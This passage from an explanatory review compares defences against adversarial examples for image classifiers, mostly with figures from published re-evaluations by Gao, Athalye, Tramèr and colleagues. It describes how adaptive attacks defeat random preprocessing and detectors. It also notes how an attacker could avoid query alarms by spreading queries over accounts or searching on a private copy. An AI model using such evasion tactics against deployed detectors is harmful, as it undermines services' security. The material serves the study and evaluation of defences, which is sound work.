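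Results for methods with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. One certified classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the guarantees were 33% and 32%.

These figures also show an advantage of detection, which achieves about the same accuracy against perturbations twice as large. But the detector that the theorem builds from a robust classifier rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled neighbour, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

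The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey it, so the theorem doesn't directly cover attacks with patches or printed glasses.

### Why random transformations help less than expected

If an attacker can prepare for any fixed transformation, the defender could instead choose one at random for each image. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found two problems with this approach.

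Most random defences are not random enough to obstruct even a standard attack. Gao and colleagues rotated ImageNet photographs by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, and ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255 still fooled the network every time. They also repeated earlier attacks on five random defences without the step that averages over the randomness. Success rates stayed between 96.1% and 100%, including 99.0% against the transformations of Guo and colleagues and 100% against the random resizing of Xie and colleagues. Each step of an iterative attack uses a new random draw, so over many steps the attack averages over the draws anyway.

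More randomness does slow the attack, but it also makes the network worse at its job. Defenders usually fix this by training the network on transformed images until the transformation no longer affects its answers. Let F be the classifier and T_θ the transformation with random setting θ. A perfectly invariant classifier satisfies

F(T_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and x

In that case, the attacker can ignore the transformation, because the defended classifier gives the same answers as the undefended one.

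Gao and colleagues work this out for a toy problem in which each example is a single number. The two classes follow normal distributions with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier labels each example by its sign. The defence adds a random amount with a mean of 1. The table applies their formulas with a standard deviation of 1 for the random amount and a perturbation budget of 0.5.

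| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Correct under attack, out of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random amount added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier refitted to the new data | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random amount lowers the classifier's accuracy under attack. The classifier looks more robust because a larger share of its correct answers survive, but it starts with fewer of them. Refitting and voting restore the lost accuracy and remove the apparent gain in robustness. For this toy problem, Gao and colleagues prove that robustness, measured by the share of correct answers that survive, always falls as invariance rises.

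Their experiments on photographs from ten ImageNet classes show a similar pattern. They used up to six of the 25 transformations that the BaRT defence draws from. Training on the transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Random noise lost much, but not all, of its protective effect in the same way.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a better defence might make the network's output vary only on adversarial images. Detectors based on prediction inconsistency already rely on this difference between adversarial and clean images, but an adaptive attacker can search for adversarial images on which the output stays stable.

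### Two surveys of re-evaluated defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven worked by making gradients hard to use, whether or not their designers intended this. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits of the original papers. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed accuracy.

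Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested 13 newer defences. Nearly all of the papers proposing these defences had included adaptive attacks, but stronger ones reduced the performance of every defence. The next table gives results from both surveys for methods that transform the image.

| Defence | Dataset | Original result | After re-evaluation |
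|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | Over 60% accuracy | 0% |
| Random resizing of Xie and colleagues | ImageNet | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| ME-Net (drops random pixels and rebuilds the image) | CIFAR-10 | 35% accuracy | 15% |
| Mixup Inference (blends the image with others) | CIFAR-10 | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
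| Roth and colleagues (compares logits with those of noisy copies) | CIFAR-10 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

The drop for Guo and colleagues is partly due to a change of attacker, since their original attacker didn't know the transformation. The 2018 attack on Xie and colleagues' random resizing worked even when it had to fool the network in all ten random draws. Mixup Inference kept 43.9% accuracy only because it was added to an adversarially trained network that reached 42.5% without it.

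Roth and colleagues' detector passed Tramèr's plausibility check, with an implied accuracy of 66% compared with 79% for the best classifier. The detector later failed, so a claim can pass the check and still be wrong.

Hu and colleagues built a detector that combined two tests. An image had to give stable outputs under random noise and lie close enough to a class boundary for a short attack to change its label. Minimal attacks such as Carlini-Wagner often fail the noise test, while the images produced by confident attacks such as PGD often lie too far from the boundary. Hu and colleagues assumed that no adversarial image would pass both tests, but Tramèr and colleagues found images that did. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

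A detector for speech recognition had the same weakness. It checks whether the transcript of the first part of a recording matches the start of the full transcript. The adaptive attack evaded it every time, and the median size of the largest change to the recording rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample. But they reported every defence they chose, and the designers of 12 confirmed the findings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner's earlier survey of ten detectors, concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial images.

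### Attackers with less knowledge or fewer attempts

The surveys assume an attacker who knows the classifier and the defence but can't predict the defence's random choices. Many real attackers know much less. An attacker without access to the classifier can build a substitute and hope that images that fool it also fool the original, but according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Guo and colleagues told Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that their own defence might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact quilting process.

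However, secrecy is hard to maintain. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) observes that attackers can often estimate the preprocessing because there are few common choices, and proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before classifying it. This avoids the weakness of MagNet's hidden autoencoders, which attackers could imitate by training their own. But a cipher wouldn't suit the image detectors compared here, because a network trained on ordinary pictures must still recognise the transformed copies.

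Athalye and colleagues argue that a realistic test should at least tell the attacker the network's design and training method and allow queries. With enough queries, an attack that uses only the final label can do as well as one that uses gradients, so the number of queries an operator allows matters a great deal.

Gao and colleagues accept that randomness can help against an attacker with few queries, because each answer becomes a less reliable guide to the next step and the attacker struggles to find an image that works consistently. An attacker may still infer the transformation and average over it on a private copy, unless the defender keeps changing the range of transformations. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of their work, reports no evidence that random preprocessing works against an attacker with full knowledge.

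Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, because an attacker who can resubmit an image needs it to work only once. They also recommend testing a fixed version of any random defence. Their advice is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings, since randomness can make an adversarial image harder to find but help an attacker who already has one that works some of the time.

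A detector has a further advantage over a purifier when the attacker must find an adversarial image by querying the live service, because the detector can raise an alarm before the search succeeds. At feature squeezing's rates on ImageNet, even failed attempts would trigger alarms about three times as often as an honest client's images. Searches that stay close to a class boundary, such as HopSkipJump's, might trigger them more often.

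However, an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, or search on a private copy and submit only the finished image. The surveys can't show how often real attackers do either, because they measure whether an attack exists, not whether somebody could find it unnoticed.
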